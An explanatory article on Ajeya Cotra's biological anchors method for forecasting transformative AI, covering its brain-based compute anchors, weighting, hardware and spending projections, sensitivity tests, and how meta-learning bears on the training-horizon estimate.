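# Biological anchors in AI timeline forecasting, and what a small model that learns quickly would show against them

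## What are biological anchors?

Biological anchors is a method for estimating when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra took the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. She used the brain, and the evolution that produced it, to guess how much computation it would take to build a comparable AI system, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. Each guess starts from a biological quantity, called an anchor, such as the computation that one human brain performs between birth and adulthood.

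People who work on this question use "timeline" to mean a forecaster's probability distribution over the date. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander described Cotra's report as the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

### Transformative AI, and why a funder wanted a date

"Transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's term. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra defined it more precisely, in terms of economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years. With transformative AI, it would grow ten times faster and double about every two and a half years.

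In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she explained that a definition based on effects lets forecasters avoid arguing about whether a machine has feelings, or whether to wait for one program or many. Such a definition is also vague about what anyone would build, so for the calculation she used a narrower stand-in, a single trained model that would speed up growth that much if copies of it were at work everywhere. She thought a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as the worker would be enough, and possibly more than enough. The stand-in could make the forecast too late if many specialised programs transform the economy before anyone trains one general model, or too early if the computing power becomes affordable before the necessary data and practice environments exist.

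In 2016, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) made the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and it put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. It called this view very contentious in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. Cotra wanted to find out whether there was a serious case for the estimate.

The answer would affect how the foundation spent a good deal of money. She told Filan that the most important question was whether one could make a compelling case for a probability in the tens of percent that the technology would arrive within 10 to 20 years. If so, AI deserved a larger share of the budget, and the foundation could be more opinionated about how to spend it, because it would probably already know which institutions were going to build the technology and with what kind of model. If the date was 40 to 80 years away, slow projects would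 look better, such as work with high-school students, long efforts to influence political parties, and broad education. The people to talk to would then be "people whose kids might be AI researchers", and current machine-learning researchers would matter much less.

### Parameters, FLOP and training compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output through a very long series of simple multiplications and additions. The numbers the network multiplies by are its parameters. They start out random, and training sets them. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's 2021 summary of the method for lay readers, gives the example of training a network to tell dogs from cats by feeding it a million labelled pictures. Nobody writes down what a cat looks like; instead, after each guess, the training procedure adjusts the parameters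 slightly so that the right answer becomes a little more likely next time.

GPT-3, a language model OpenAI presented in 2020, was the most advanced system of its day and the one Cotra's readers had in mind. It was trained to predict how passages of text continue, and it had 175 billion parameters (Brown, Mann et al., 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). The largest earlier model of the same general kind had 17 billion, and the first, built not long before, had 100 million. Cotra treated a parameter as broadly analogous to a synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell influences another. By that comparison, GPT-3 was somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain and well under 1% of the size of a human brain, which has roughly 100 trillion synapses.

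Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and computer speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, which was about 10^23 for GPT-3. A supercomputer running continuously at 10^17 FLOP/s would take about twelve days to perform that many. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so at that price GPT-3's training compute would cost roughly a million dollars.

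Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 summary of the report, a machine perhaps ten times better than an ordinary desktop can run GPT-3, but training GPT-3 on that same machine would take tens to hundreds of years. This difference is the reason for most of Cotra's calculation.

Making a model bigger increases the compute needed to train it in two ways. Each additional parameter adds arithmetic to every example, and a model with more parameters also needs more examples to set their values. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as theory roughly suggests, a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute. The larger model performs better, and by 2020 researchers had found that the improvement followed smooth curves, a regularity they call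 scaling. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and saw fairly steady gains on most tasks as size increased.

Compute appeals to forecasters because it follows smooth curves. Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to Cotra's report in 2022, adds that compute is easy to measure, whereas "data" and "algorithms" have no standard units. It also points out that several of the designs behind modern AI had existed for decades before researchers had enough compute to make them competitive. By Epoch's figures, the compute used in training had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms had grown 44-fold since 2012. The 44-fold figure comes from image recognition alone, so the comparison deserves some caution.

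### Forecasts from the brain before 2020

People were using the brain's computing power to forecast when AI would arrive long before Cotra's report. The roboticist Hans Moravec made such a forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the approach. Forecasters estimate how many operations per second the brain performs, then extrapolate the falling price of computers to predict when a machine that powerful will cost something like $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra told Filan that these forecasts tended to put human-level AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030. People still disagree about how far off Moravec's own predictions have been.

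Cotra objected that these forecasts left out most of the computation needed, which goes into finding a program that makes a computer behave like a brain. Without that program, a computer as powerful as a brain is no use for the purpose. This was already a practical problem when her report came out. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with about 10^15 as the central figure, and a supercomputer in Japan could do 10^17. By the central estimate, that supercomputer had the power of a hundred brains, and Alexander asked why its owners did not have even one AI.

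Cotra answered that nobody had yet done the computation needed to find the right program. In modern AI, the search for a program is done by training, and training a model that needs a supercomputer just to run would take vastly more computation than any supercomputer of the time could deliver. Her anchors are different guesses at how much computation the training would take, ranging from the computation in one human childhood to the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. She said that others may have sketched the point briefly in public before, but that hers was the first thorough treatment.

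She also hoped to correct a habit she had noticed in conversation, which was that few people gave much probability to dates between the very near and the distant future. People who accepted Kurzweil's argument thought human-level AI could come any day, because the hardware was nearly cheap enough. People who doubted that current methods could get there named dates 70 years away. Estimating the cost of training makes the dates in between plausible, because training might cost enormously more than running one brain-sized computer and still become affordable within a few decades.

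Filan asked her why forecasters should use biology at all, when they could simply extrapolate from AI progress. She replied that nobody agrees on how to measure that progress. She had heard confident arguments for very different timelines. Some people said that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and was therefore a thousand years away. Others said that vision, hearing, motor control and language were all solved, so combining them would take only a couple of years. The brain is a rough measure, but people can at least use evidence to argue about its computing power.

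### The 2020 forecast

Cotra wrote the report between about May 2019 and July 2020. She combined the anchors into a single estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more efficient training would become and how much developers would be willing to spend. From these, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

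The spread of the forecast is at least as important as its median, though people often remember only the median, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, so a foundation planning in 2020 had to take seriously an arrival only eleven years away. It also put more than a fifth of the probability after 2100. When Filan asked whether people should have been very uncertain about the date before the report came out, Cotra said yes, and that they should be very uncertain after it too.

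Her estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model was even more uncertain, spanning some 22 orders of magnitude. This translates into decades rather than millennia because computation gets cheaper so quickly. She assumed that its price would halve about every two and a half years, which alone is a tenfold fall in a little over eight years. Better algorithms and bigger budgets make still more compute effectively available, so a tenfold error in the compute estimate moves the date by less than a decade, as long as the trends hold.

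In the post announcing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described the numbers as "very much in flux", said they did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked readers not to share the key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. She expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could get in the way, and too pessimistic about the distant future, because researchers would probably have found approaches other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Most forecasters now expect earlier dates than hers; Alexander put the range of opinion in 2026 at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

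### Learning an unfamiliar game in an afternoon

Suppose a woman spends an afternoon playing a board game she has never seen before. A friend reads out the rules. She loses the first round badly, notices why, and does better in the second. By evening, after perhaps four or five rounds, she is a decent opponent.

In 2021 Cotra could still tell Filan that researchers had trained many models on many tasks, and that the models always took longer than people to learn a task. Researchers usually taught a model a new language task by training it further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, whereas a person can tell whether a sentence describes something happy or sad just from being asked.

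Meta-learning tries to close this gap by training a system to become good at learning new tasks. It has two loops of learning, one inside the other. The outer loop is the long, expensive training that sets the parameters. The inner loop is what the trained system does when it meets something new. In GPT-3, the inner loop took a form that Brown and colleagues call in-context learning. They put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the model's input, and the model carried on with the task without any change to its parameters. For instance, it could use a made-up word in a sentence after reading one definition. They left open whether the model really learns a new task in such cases or only recognises a pattern from its training. They did find that larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones, which fits the idea that quicker learning requires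 a larger model, and so more compute.

At 10^15 FLOP/s, the woman's brain used about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP over her four-hour afternoon, roughly a seven-thousandth of what went into GPT-3. But she also had decades of experience and a brain that, as Cotra suggested to Filan, may learn efficiently because evolution spent a very long time finding a good way to learn. Building a machine that learns as efficiently would require some version of that search, the outer loop, and the forecast depends in part on how much compute it would take. Karnofsky named meta-learning as one way AI might arrive earlier than Cotra's model implied, though as far as he knew it had not had great success by 2021. Cotra said that a model that mastered long puzzle games on much less compute than she expected would be the kind of result to change her mind.

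If someone trained a small model for a few thousand dollars and it could learn an unfamiliar game in an afternoon, the large amount of training compute in Cotra's estimate might be unnecessary and her dates much too late. But the result might only mean that games are easier to learn than economically important work.

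## How does the model turn a brain into a date?

Cotra estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and how much the best-funded project could buy in each later year. The forecast for a given year is the probability that the project could afford enough compute by then.

### From synapses to parameters

Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain is the product of three numbers. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, each synapse fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second, and each firing is equivalent to about one to ten FLOP. If 10^15 synapses each fire once a second and each firing counts as one FLOP, the total is 10^15 FLOP/s. The lowest values give 10^13 FLOP/s and the highest give 2 × 10^16, a range that covers most of Carlsmith's.

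This count ignores computation inside the nerve cells. Cotra told Filan that this matters only if a neuron's internal processing takes more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse's firing, because the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. People who think the figure is too low mostly suspect that the brain does a lot more computation somewhere that nobody has fully appreciated. Carlsmith investigated many such possibilities, talked to experts, and found most of the possibilities implausible. Other critics object to the brain comparison itself.

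An artificial model might need more or less computation than a brain. Cotra thought a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten. But she also thought human designs tend to be about a hundred times less efficient than nature's. Eyes are smaller than cameras, take less energy to make and see in finer detail. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do, but are far more expensive to manufacture. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, had briefly compared human-made devices with their natural counterparts and found that the devices typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. Combining the two adjustments, Cotra settled on ten times the brain's figure, or 10^16 FLOP/s.

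Strictly, the unit is FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, about three or four words for a language model. Even if a computer runs the model a thousand times faster than a person thinks, each subjective second takes the same amount of arithmetic.

Cotra also needed the number of parameters, because that determines how much data the model must train on. A given type of neural network uses a roughly fixed number of operations per parameter to process each input, usually between 1 and 100. She guessed that a model working at human speed would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. People speak about two and a half words a second and read about four, and a fighter pilot can react in about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per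 second, so a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per second could have from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra expected developers to keep the number of parameters down so that they would need less training data, and chose a central value of about 3 × 10^14, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3 has.

### The formula behind the neural-network anchors

Three of the six anchors use these figures directly. Cotra calls them the neural-network anchors, and together they carry 65% of the weight. For each of them, she multiplied three quantities:

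training compute = FLOP per subjective second × training horizon × number of data points

where

number of data points = 1,700 × (number of parameters)^0.8

The exponent of 0.8 means that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as much data. Cotra took this relationship from machine-learning theory and the training of existing models, though later research revised it.

The training horizon, which Cotra's report calls the "effective horizon length", is the amount of experience a model must go through before it gets one useful piece of feedback. In other words, it is how much experience counts as one data point. Cotra gave Filan several examples. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting each word, so its horizon can be a second or less. A model that plays the strategy game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute match before it gets feedback on whether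 it won. A model could also work on a hard mathematics problem for an hour before checking its answer. In evolution, one data point takes years, because an animal has to live that long before it either reproduces or fails to.

A long horizon is different from unreliable feedback. If trainers told an image-recognition model whether it was right only once in every ten guesses, it would need more images, but it could process them in parallel. A model learning to make coffee has to walk to the kitchen, put on the pot, wait for it to boil and pour a cup, in that order, before anyone can judge the result. Trainers can shorten the horizon by rewarding each step in the right direction, and they usually try to.

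Cotra was willing to assume that feedback would remain about as noisy as it had been in earlier training, but she gave the horizon its own term in the formula because horizons seemed to be getting longer. The game-playing models of 2015 took account of roughly the next seven seconds, and those of 2020 took account of the next five to ten minutes.

She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, with the long end in play because a model might need months of experience to show whether it had become a better learner. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and divided the range into three, with one neural-network anchor for each part:

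- The short horizon runs from 1 second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- The medium horizon runs from 17 minutes to about a week and a half, with a median of 8.8 hours.
- The long horizon runs from there to 32 years, with a median of about one year.

Within each part, she treated every tenfold step as equally likely.

The medium horizon, which Cotra thought the most likely of the three, shows how the calculation works. Its median of 8.8 hours is about 3.2 × 10^4 seconds. At 10^16 FLOP per second, each data point takes 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so GPT-3's entire training compute is enough for only about 300 of them. The formula gives a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. Multiplying that number by the FLOP per data point gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, or two trillion times what was used to train GPT-3.

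Cotra's median for this anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about seven times lower than this multiplication gives. She combined whole probability distributions, and multiplying their middle values reproduces her results only roughly. For the short horizon, the multiplication gives 2 × 10^32, while her median is 10^31, which implies about 30 trillion data points instead of 650 trillion. For the long horizon, it gives 2 × 10^38, and her median is 10^38. These discrepancies of up to twentyfold are small compared with the seven orders of magnitude between her short and long medians, six of which come from the horizon itself.

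### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

Cotra could calculate the lifetime anchor without knowing the size of the model. She took the time from birth to a person's most productive age to be a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time, only about ten times GPT-3's training compute.

She then raised the figure a thousandfold, a choice she described as somewhat arbitrary. One of her reasons was that existing models needed far more experience than people do. Reading GPT-3's training text would take a person about a hundred of these 32-year lifetimes, and AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, trained on the equivalent of 10,000. Another was that babies may be born with an intuitive grasp of physics, faces or the structure of language. Developers would have to find a way to build that knowledge into the model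 or give it extra training to acquire it.

The genome anchor starts from the 750 megabytes of information in human DNA. Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, a much smaller space than all possible large brains, and researchers might be able to do something similar. Cotra therefore kept the formula and the 10^16 FLOP per second, but reduced the parameter count to 750 million, one per byte. She set the horizon between 1 and 32 years to match the long feedback times of evolution. The median was about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

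A model like this would do more than ten million operations per parameter every second, while Cotra expected an ordinary network to do at most a thousand. She doubted that anyone could design such a compact model quickly, because if compact designs worked well, researchers would already be using them to save on training. She was more sympathetic to another interpretation, in which developers train an ordinary large network and the size of the genome only indicates how many of the data points have to be long.

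The evolution anchor covers all the computation in animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared about 600 million years ago, a period Cotra rounded to 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at any moment. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP every second, or 10^41 over the period. All the human brains alive today perform nearly as much per second as the worms, but there were no humans for most of evolutionary history.

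Cotra did not lower this estimate to account for ways she thought human engineers could improve on natural selection, such as using smaller populations or giving clearer signals about which individuals were doing well. She left the figure alone partly because she might have undercounted elsewhere, for example by ignoring whatever came before true neurons.

### Weighting the anchors

Before combining the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability she gave to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around a million dollars. If that were enough for a transformative model, she argued, somebody would already have trained one, or at least something with massive economic effects. She set the probability of anything below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced it for amounts up to 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. This removed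 about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the other anchors hardly changed.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median training compute, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like model, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
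| Genome | Brain-like computation, one parameter per byte of DNA | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like model, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like model, feedback after months or years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | No estimate | 10% |

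Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise, and that almost all the criticism she had received was about them. Some people thought the lifetime anchor was right, while others thought that nothing would work with less compute than evolution used.

She began with the evolution anchor, which requires the most computation, and put the chance that this much or less would be enough at 90%. This was partly because AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution had used. By her figures, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolutionary history. She could see someone defending 75%, but not 50% or less.

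Cotra gave an 80% chance that the computation in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough. She regarded this anchor as a cautious default because it scales up the networks of 2020 to about ten times the brain's computing power and assumes that nobody finds a way around the long wait for feedback. For the evolution anchor she raised the chance to 90%, and the difference of 10 percentage points became that anchor's weight.

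She gave the medium horizon 30%, the largest share of the 80%. If a model needed months of experience to show whether it was learning well, she thought it quite plausible that researchers could find ways to judge it 100 to 1,000 times sooner, after hours or days. Getting down to seconds would take a much bigger reduction. She still gave the short horizon 20%, because several researchers had told her that most of the training compute might go into learning to predict what comes next, where feedback is immediate. The long horizon got 15%, the genome anchor 10% and the lifetime anchor 5%.

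The remaining 10% is for "none of these". Cotra had no way to estimate how much compute would be enough in that case, so she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century. The forecast therefore cannot rise above 90% before 2100, however cheap computing becomes.

### What a project could afford

The supply side depends on the price of computing, how much a developer will spend on one training run, and algorithmic progress, meaning the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

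According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected the price of computing to fall by a factor of a million and then level off. That fall takes about 50 years if the price halves every two and a half years, a rate she chose as a compromise between two periods. Until the mid-2000s, the computing power that a dollar bought had doubled every one to two years, but between 2008 and 2018 each doubling took three to four years. The forum post *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes her reasons. She thought the recent slowdown was probably more informative, but the faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change in the underlying technology. A newly released chip also seemed to be a bigger improvement than the slower trend implied.

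Cotra expected some further savings from designing chips specifically for AI. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her estimate of a one-time sixfold gain within five to ten years, with about threefold from spending less on moving data around and twofold from doing the arithmetic at lower precision. Cotra thought the price forecast was the most likely of her estimates to be knowably wrong, because she had neither interviewed hardware experts nor read the industry's forecasts. She trusted it only until about 2040.

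For spending, she assumed that the cost of the most expensive training run would double about every six months until it reached $1 billion in 2025. For later years, she considered how much a company could raise if it believed it could train a transformative model. In 2019, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and she thought a large technology company might be able to borrow another 10% to 50% of its market value. A project costing hundreds of billions of dollars therefore seemed possible by 2040. The company would also have to pay for staff, data and smaller experiments, so she put the final training run at $100 billion. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, spending would have to double roughly every two years.

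Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. Her precedents were the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four most expensive years. With spending doubling every two years, a training run would reach the cap in the early 2040s, and after that spending could grow only as fast as the economy.

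For algorithmic progress, she relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models, released between 2012 and 2019, until each matched the performance of the 2012 model. The newest needed 44 times less compute than the oldest, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

Cotra expected slower progress towards a transformative model. Researchers can work directly on improving their score on a well-defined image test, but they cannot measure how efficiently they are training a kind of model that does not exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome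 anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor.

Cotra also limited how far the compute requirement could fall from its 2020 level. The limit was a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, a thousandfold for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, ten-thousandfold for the long-horizon anchor and a hundred-thousandfold for the evolution anchor. The limits were tighter for anchors with lower starting requirements because a model that needs less compute leaves researchers less waste to remove. She had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

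### From two curves to a probability

For each year, the calculation multiplies the budget for one training run by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. It then works out how likely it is, under each anchor, that this much compute would be enough, after allowing for algorithmic progress. If the affordable compute in some year covers 60% of the medium-horizon anchor's distribution, that anchor, which has a weight of 30%, adds 18 percentage points to the year's probability. The total is the sum of the contributions from all six anchors.

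Cotra's assumptions are simple enough to check roughly by hand. Algorithmic progress eventually lowers the medium-horizon anchor's median from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31 FLOP. In 2040, a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so a budget of $100 billion pays for 2.6 × 10^30, less than a tenth of the lowered requirement. By 2050, a dollar buys 16 times as much, and a budget of 1% of American GDP, about $500 billion, pays for 2 × 10^32 FLOP, around seven times the requirement. Affordable compute therefore passes this anchor's median in the mid-2040s.

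According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, every anchor except evolution gives at least a 50% chance by about 2060, while the evolution anchor doesn't reach 50% until about 2090. Weighting the anchors as Cotra does gives her median of 2052. The curve rises quickly in the first half of the century and then flattens, largely because the model's ceilings end algorithmic progress after about 45 years and the fall in hardware prices after about 50. After that, economic growth is the only source of additional compute.

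All of these dates are for when a project can afford the compute, but using it also takes time. Filan pointed out that a computer running at 10^20 FLOP/s would need about 10^5 days, or roughly 300 years, to perform 10^30 FLOP. Cotra replied that developers could do much of the work in parallel. Research suggested that a model with 100 million data points to learn from could often process 100,000 of them at a time, which would take only 1,000 successive steps. She was less sure that this would work for the evolution anchor or for very long horizons, where each data point takes years of experience. Including the delay might have made some of the later dates even later, but she had concentrated on the chance of an early arrival.

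### Which inputs move the median

Cotra told Filan that the brain's computing power was the most important number to get right, because every anchor depends on it in some way. In the neural-network anchors, raising the brain estimate tenfold raises training compute about 63-fold, because the model needs ten times as much compute per second and has ten times as many parameters, which need 6.3 times as much data. Cotra ranked the training horizon second in importance.

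Despite the arguments over how to weight the anchors, several changes to the weights barely move the median date. It stayed about the same when Cotra gave all the anchors equal weight, or used only the three neural-network anchors. Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes it either, because the anchors that require less compute and those that require more roughly cancel out. The weights matter more for the early years. Equal weights would more than triple the lifetime anchor's share, and Cotra acknowledged that they gave quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years, the period her employer cared about most.

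Changing the growth rates can move the median by decades, because the effects compound. If the price of computing halved every three and a half years instead of every two and a half, a dollar in 2050 would buy about a tenth as much compute.

Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tested the model with growth rates from the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. Just over 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, supplied the rates. They expected hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years, from a base of $35 million in 2024. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms and expected the compute requirement to halve every 1.6 years, although they were asked only about image recognition. With these inputs and Cotra's anchors unchanged, the median date moved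 from about 2050 to about 2090.

Spending made the biggest difference. Spending that doubles every two years grows about 180-fold over 15 years, but only about three and a half times if it doubles every 8.4 years. The result is better evidence of how sensitive the model is than of when transformative AI will arrive. By the time Hadshar published it in July 2023, the largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters had predicted for the end of 2024. The superforecasters also did not believe the model's output. It gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their inputs, but their median answer was 3.75% when the institute asked them directly.

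Cotra gave the compute requirement a full probability distribution but entered each supply-side rate as a single number. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the final curve therefore omits her uncertainty about prices, budgets and algorithms. The post also argues that hardware prices will probably keep halving only every three to four years, or more slowly, so the forecast should be later and less certain. But a commenter replied that extra uncertainty would raise the chance of very early dates as well as very late ones. Algorithmic progress was the input Cotra had studied least, and her error in estimating it later proved to be the largest reason her forecast was too late.

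## Where does meta-learning enter the calculation?

Meta-learning affects Cotra's forecast through the training horizon, which is how long a model has to run before its trainers can tell whether their last adjustment helped. If a transformative model has to be good at learning new things, its trainers may have to watch it learn something before they can tell. People take months to learn a trade, and the longer the trainers have to wait, the more compute training requires. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether they have to wait that long, or whether practice on short tasks is enough to produce a model that also learns well over months.

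### Training a learner

Researchers have worked out meta-learning most explicitly for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that bring more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions in one task. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that meta-reinforcement learning instead produces a learning procedure, which turns experience of a task into a policy.

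They give the example of a robot cook. No two kitchens have the same layout, and the pots and spices are often out of sight. Training the robot from scratch in each new kitchen would take too long, and its random early movements could be dangerous. Its makers could instead train it in many practice kitchens and reward it for quickly finding its way around each one.

The outer loop picks a task, lets the inner loop attempt it several times, adds up the rewards, and adjusts the parameters so that the next learner does slightly better. Each attempt is an episode, and all the episodes on one task make up a trial, which some researchers call a lifetime. The outer loop tries to increase this quantity:

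value of a learner = average over many tasks of (reward in episode K + … + reward in episode H)

Here H is the last episode of the trial and K is the first one that counts. If K is zero, the learner has to do well from the start. A higher K lets it practice and take risks in the earlier episodes, which don't count. For the woman who spent an afternoon learning a board game, each round is an episode and the afternoon is the trial.

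In a toy problem where an agent must find an unmarked goal on a circle, a meta-trained agent can adapt within a handful of episodes, whereas an ordinary algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions. But Beck and colleagues warn that meta-training needs much more data than ordinary training, and that the resulting agent may do badly on tasks unlike those it trained on.

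*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) is a well-known early version that uses a recurrent network, a neural network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. In the outer loop, a slow, general-purpose algorithm adjusts the network's parameters. During a trial the parameters stay fixed, and the network stores what it learns about the task in its internal state, which lasts from one episode to the next. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that nobody has to program a strategy for exploring. The outer loop maximizes total reward over all the episodes, so the network does best if it explores quickly and then uses what it has found. On small problems, the learned procedure performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms that had been proved optimal.

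According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), the inner loop can update in a completely different way from the outer loop and have built-in assumptions that the outer algorithm lacks. A slow and wasteful training method can therefore produce a quick learner.

### Learning as a by-product of predicting text

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text, without any trials, and in-context learning appeared anyway. Brown and colleagues considered the result closest in structure to RL², because the model adapts through its internal activity while its parameters stay fixed.

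Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest why prediction might have this effect. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, they argue that a model will develop some kind of in-context learning whenever earlier parts of a sequence help to predict later parts. For example, to work out what "it" means in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to combine several pieces of information from earlier in the sentence. Similarly, to continue a list of English words with their French translations, a model has to infer a relation from the earlier pairs and apply it to the next word. Ordinary writing is full of such dependencies, and a model that uses them predicts better.

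This matters for the compute estimate because GPT-3 received feedback after every word. It acquired an inner loop with a training horizon of about a second, and nobody had to wait until the end of a trial to measure how well it had learned. If the same approach could produce a model that learns over days or months, most of the compute in the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors would be unnecessary.

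GPT-3 was weak evidence for that. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 had probably learned some skills on the spot, such as unscrambling words or using invented ones, but must have learned translation during training. Cotra noted in 2020 that most of the tasks GPT-3 managed were ones a person would know how to do from the description and could finish in under a minute. GPT-3's input was also limited to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). That is about eleven minutes of text at the reading speed Cotra assumed, so its training could not have rewarded learning over a longer period.

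### The same model at three horizons

By Cotra's full definition, which AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes, feedback is useful once it shows with some confidence whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Suppose trainers want a model that can master a new job in a month, and are comparing two slightly different versions. Both do badly at first, and the better learner may pull ahead only after weeks, so the trainers have to run both for about a month to get one useful comparison.

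The mathematics of meta-learning supports counting a whole trial as one data point. Beck and colleagues show that a trial is equivalent to a single long episode of a larger problem in which the model does not initially know which task it faces.

In the table below, the model is always the one from Cotra's central estimate, with 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^14 parameters. Her formula gives it about 6.5 × 10^14 data points in every case.

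| Training horizon | Compute per data point | Total training compute | Total experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10^16 FLOP | 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP | 20 million years |
| One hour | 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^34 FLOP | 74 billion years |
| One month | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^37 FLOP | 53 trillion years |

Going from a second to an hour multiplies the total by 3,600, and going from an hour to a month multiplies it by another 720. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for only about twelve month-long data points. Moving from the top row to the bottom row shifts the forecast by decades.

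The formula assumes that training compute rises in direct proportion to the horizon. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a forum discussion of that assumption, gives a reason to expect this. When a model takes thousands of actions before it gets a result, it is hard to tell which actions helped. The estimates of how to adjust the parameters become noisier as the horizon grows, and the model needs proportionally more experience to average out the noise.

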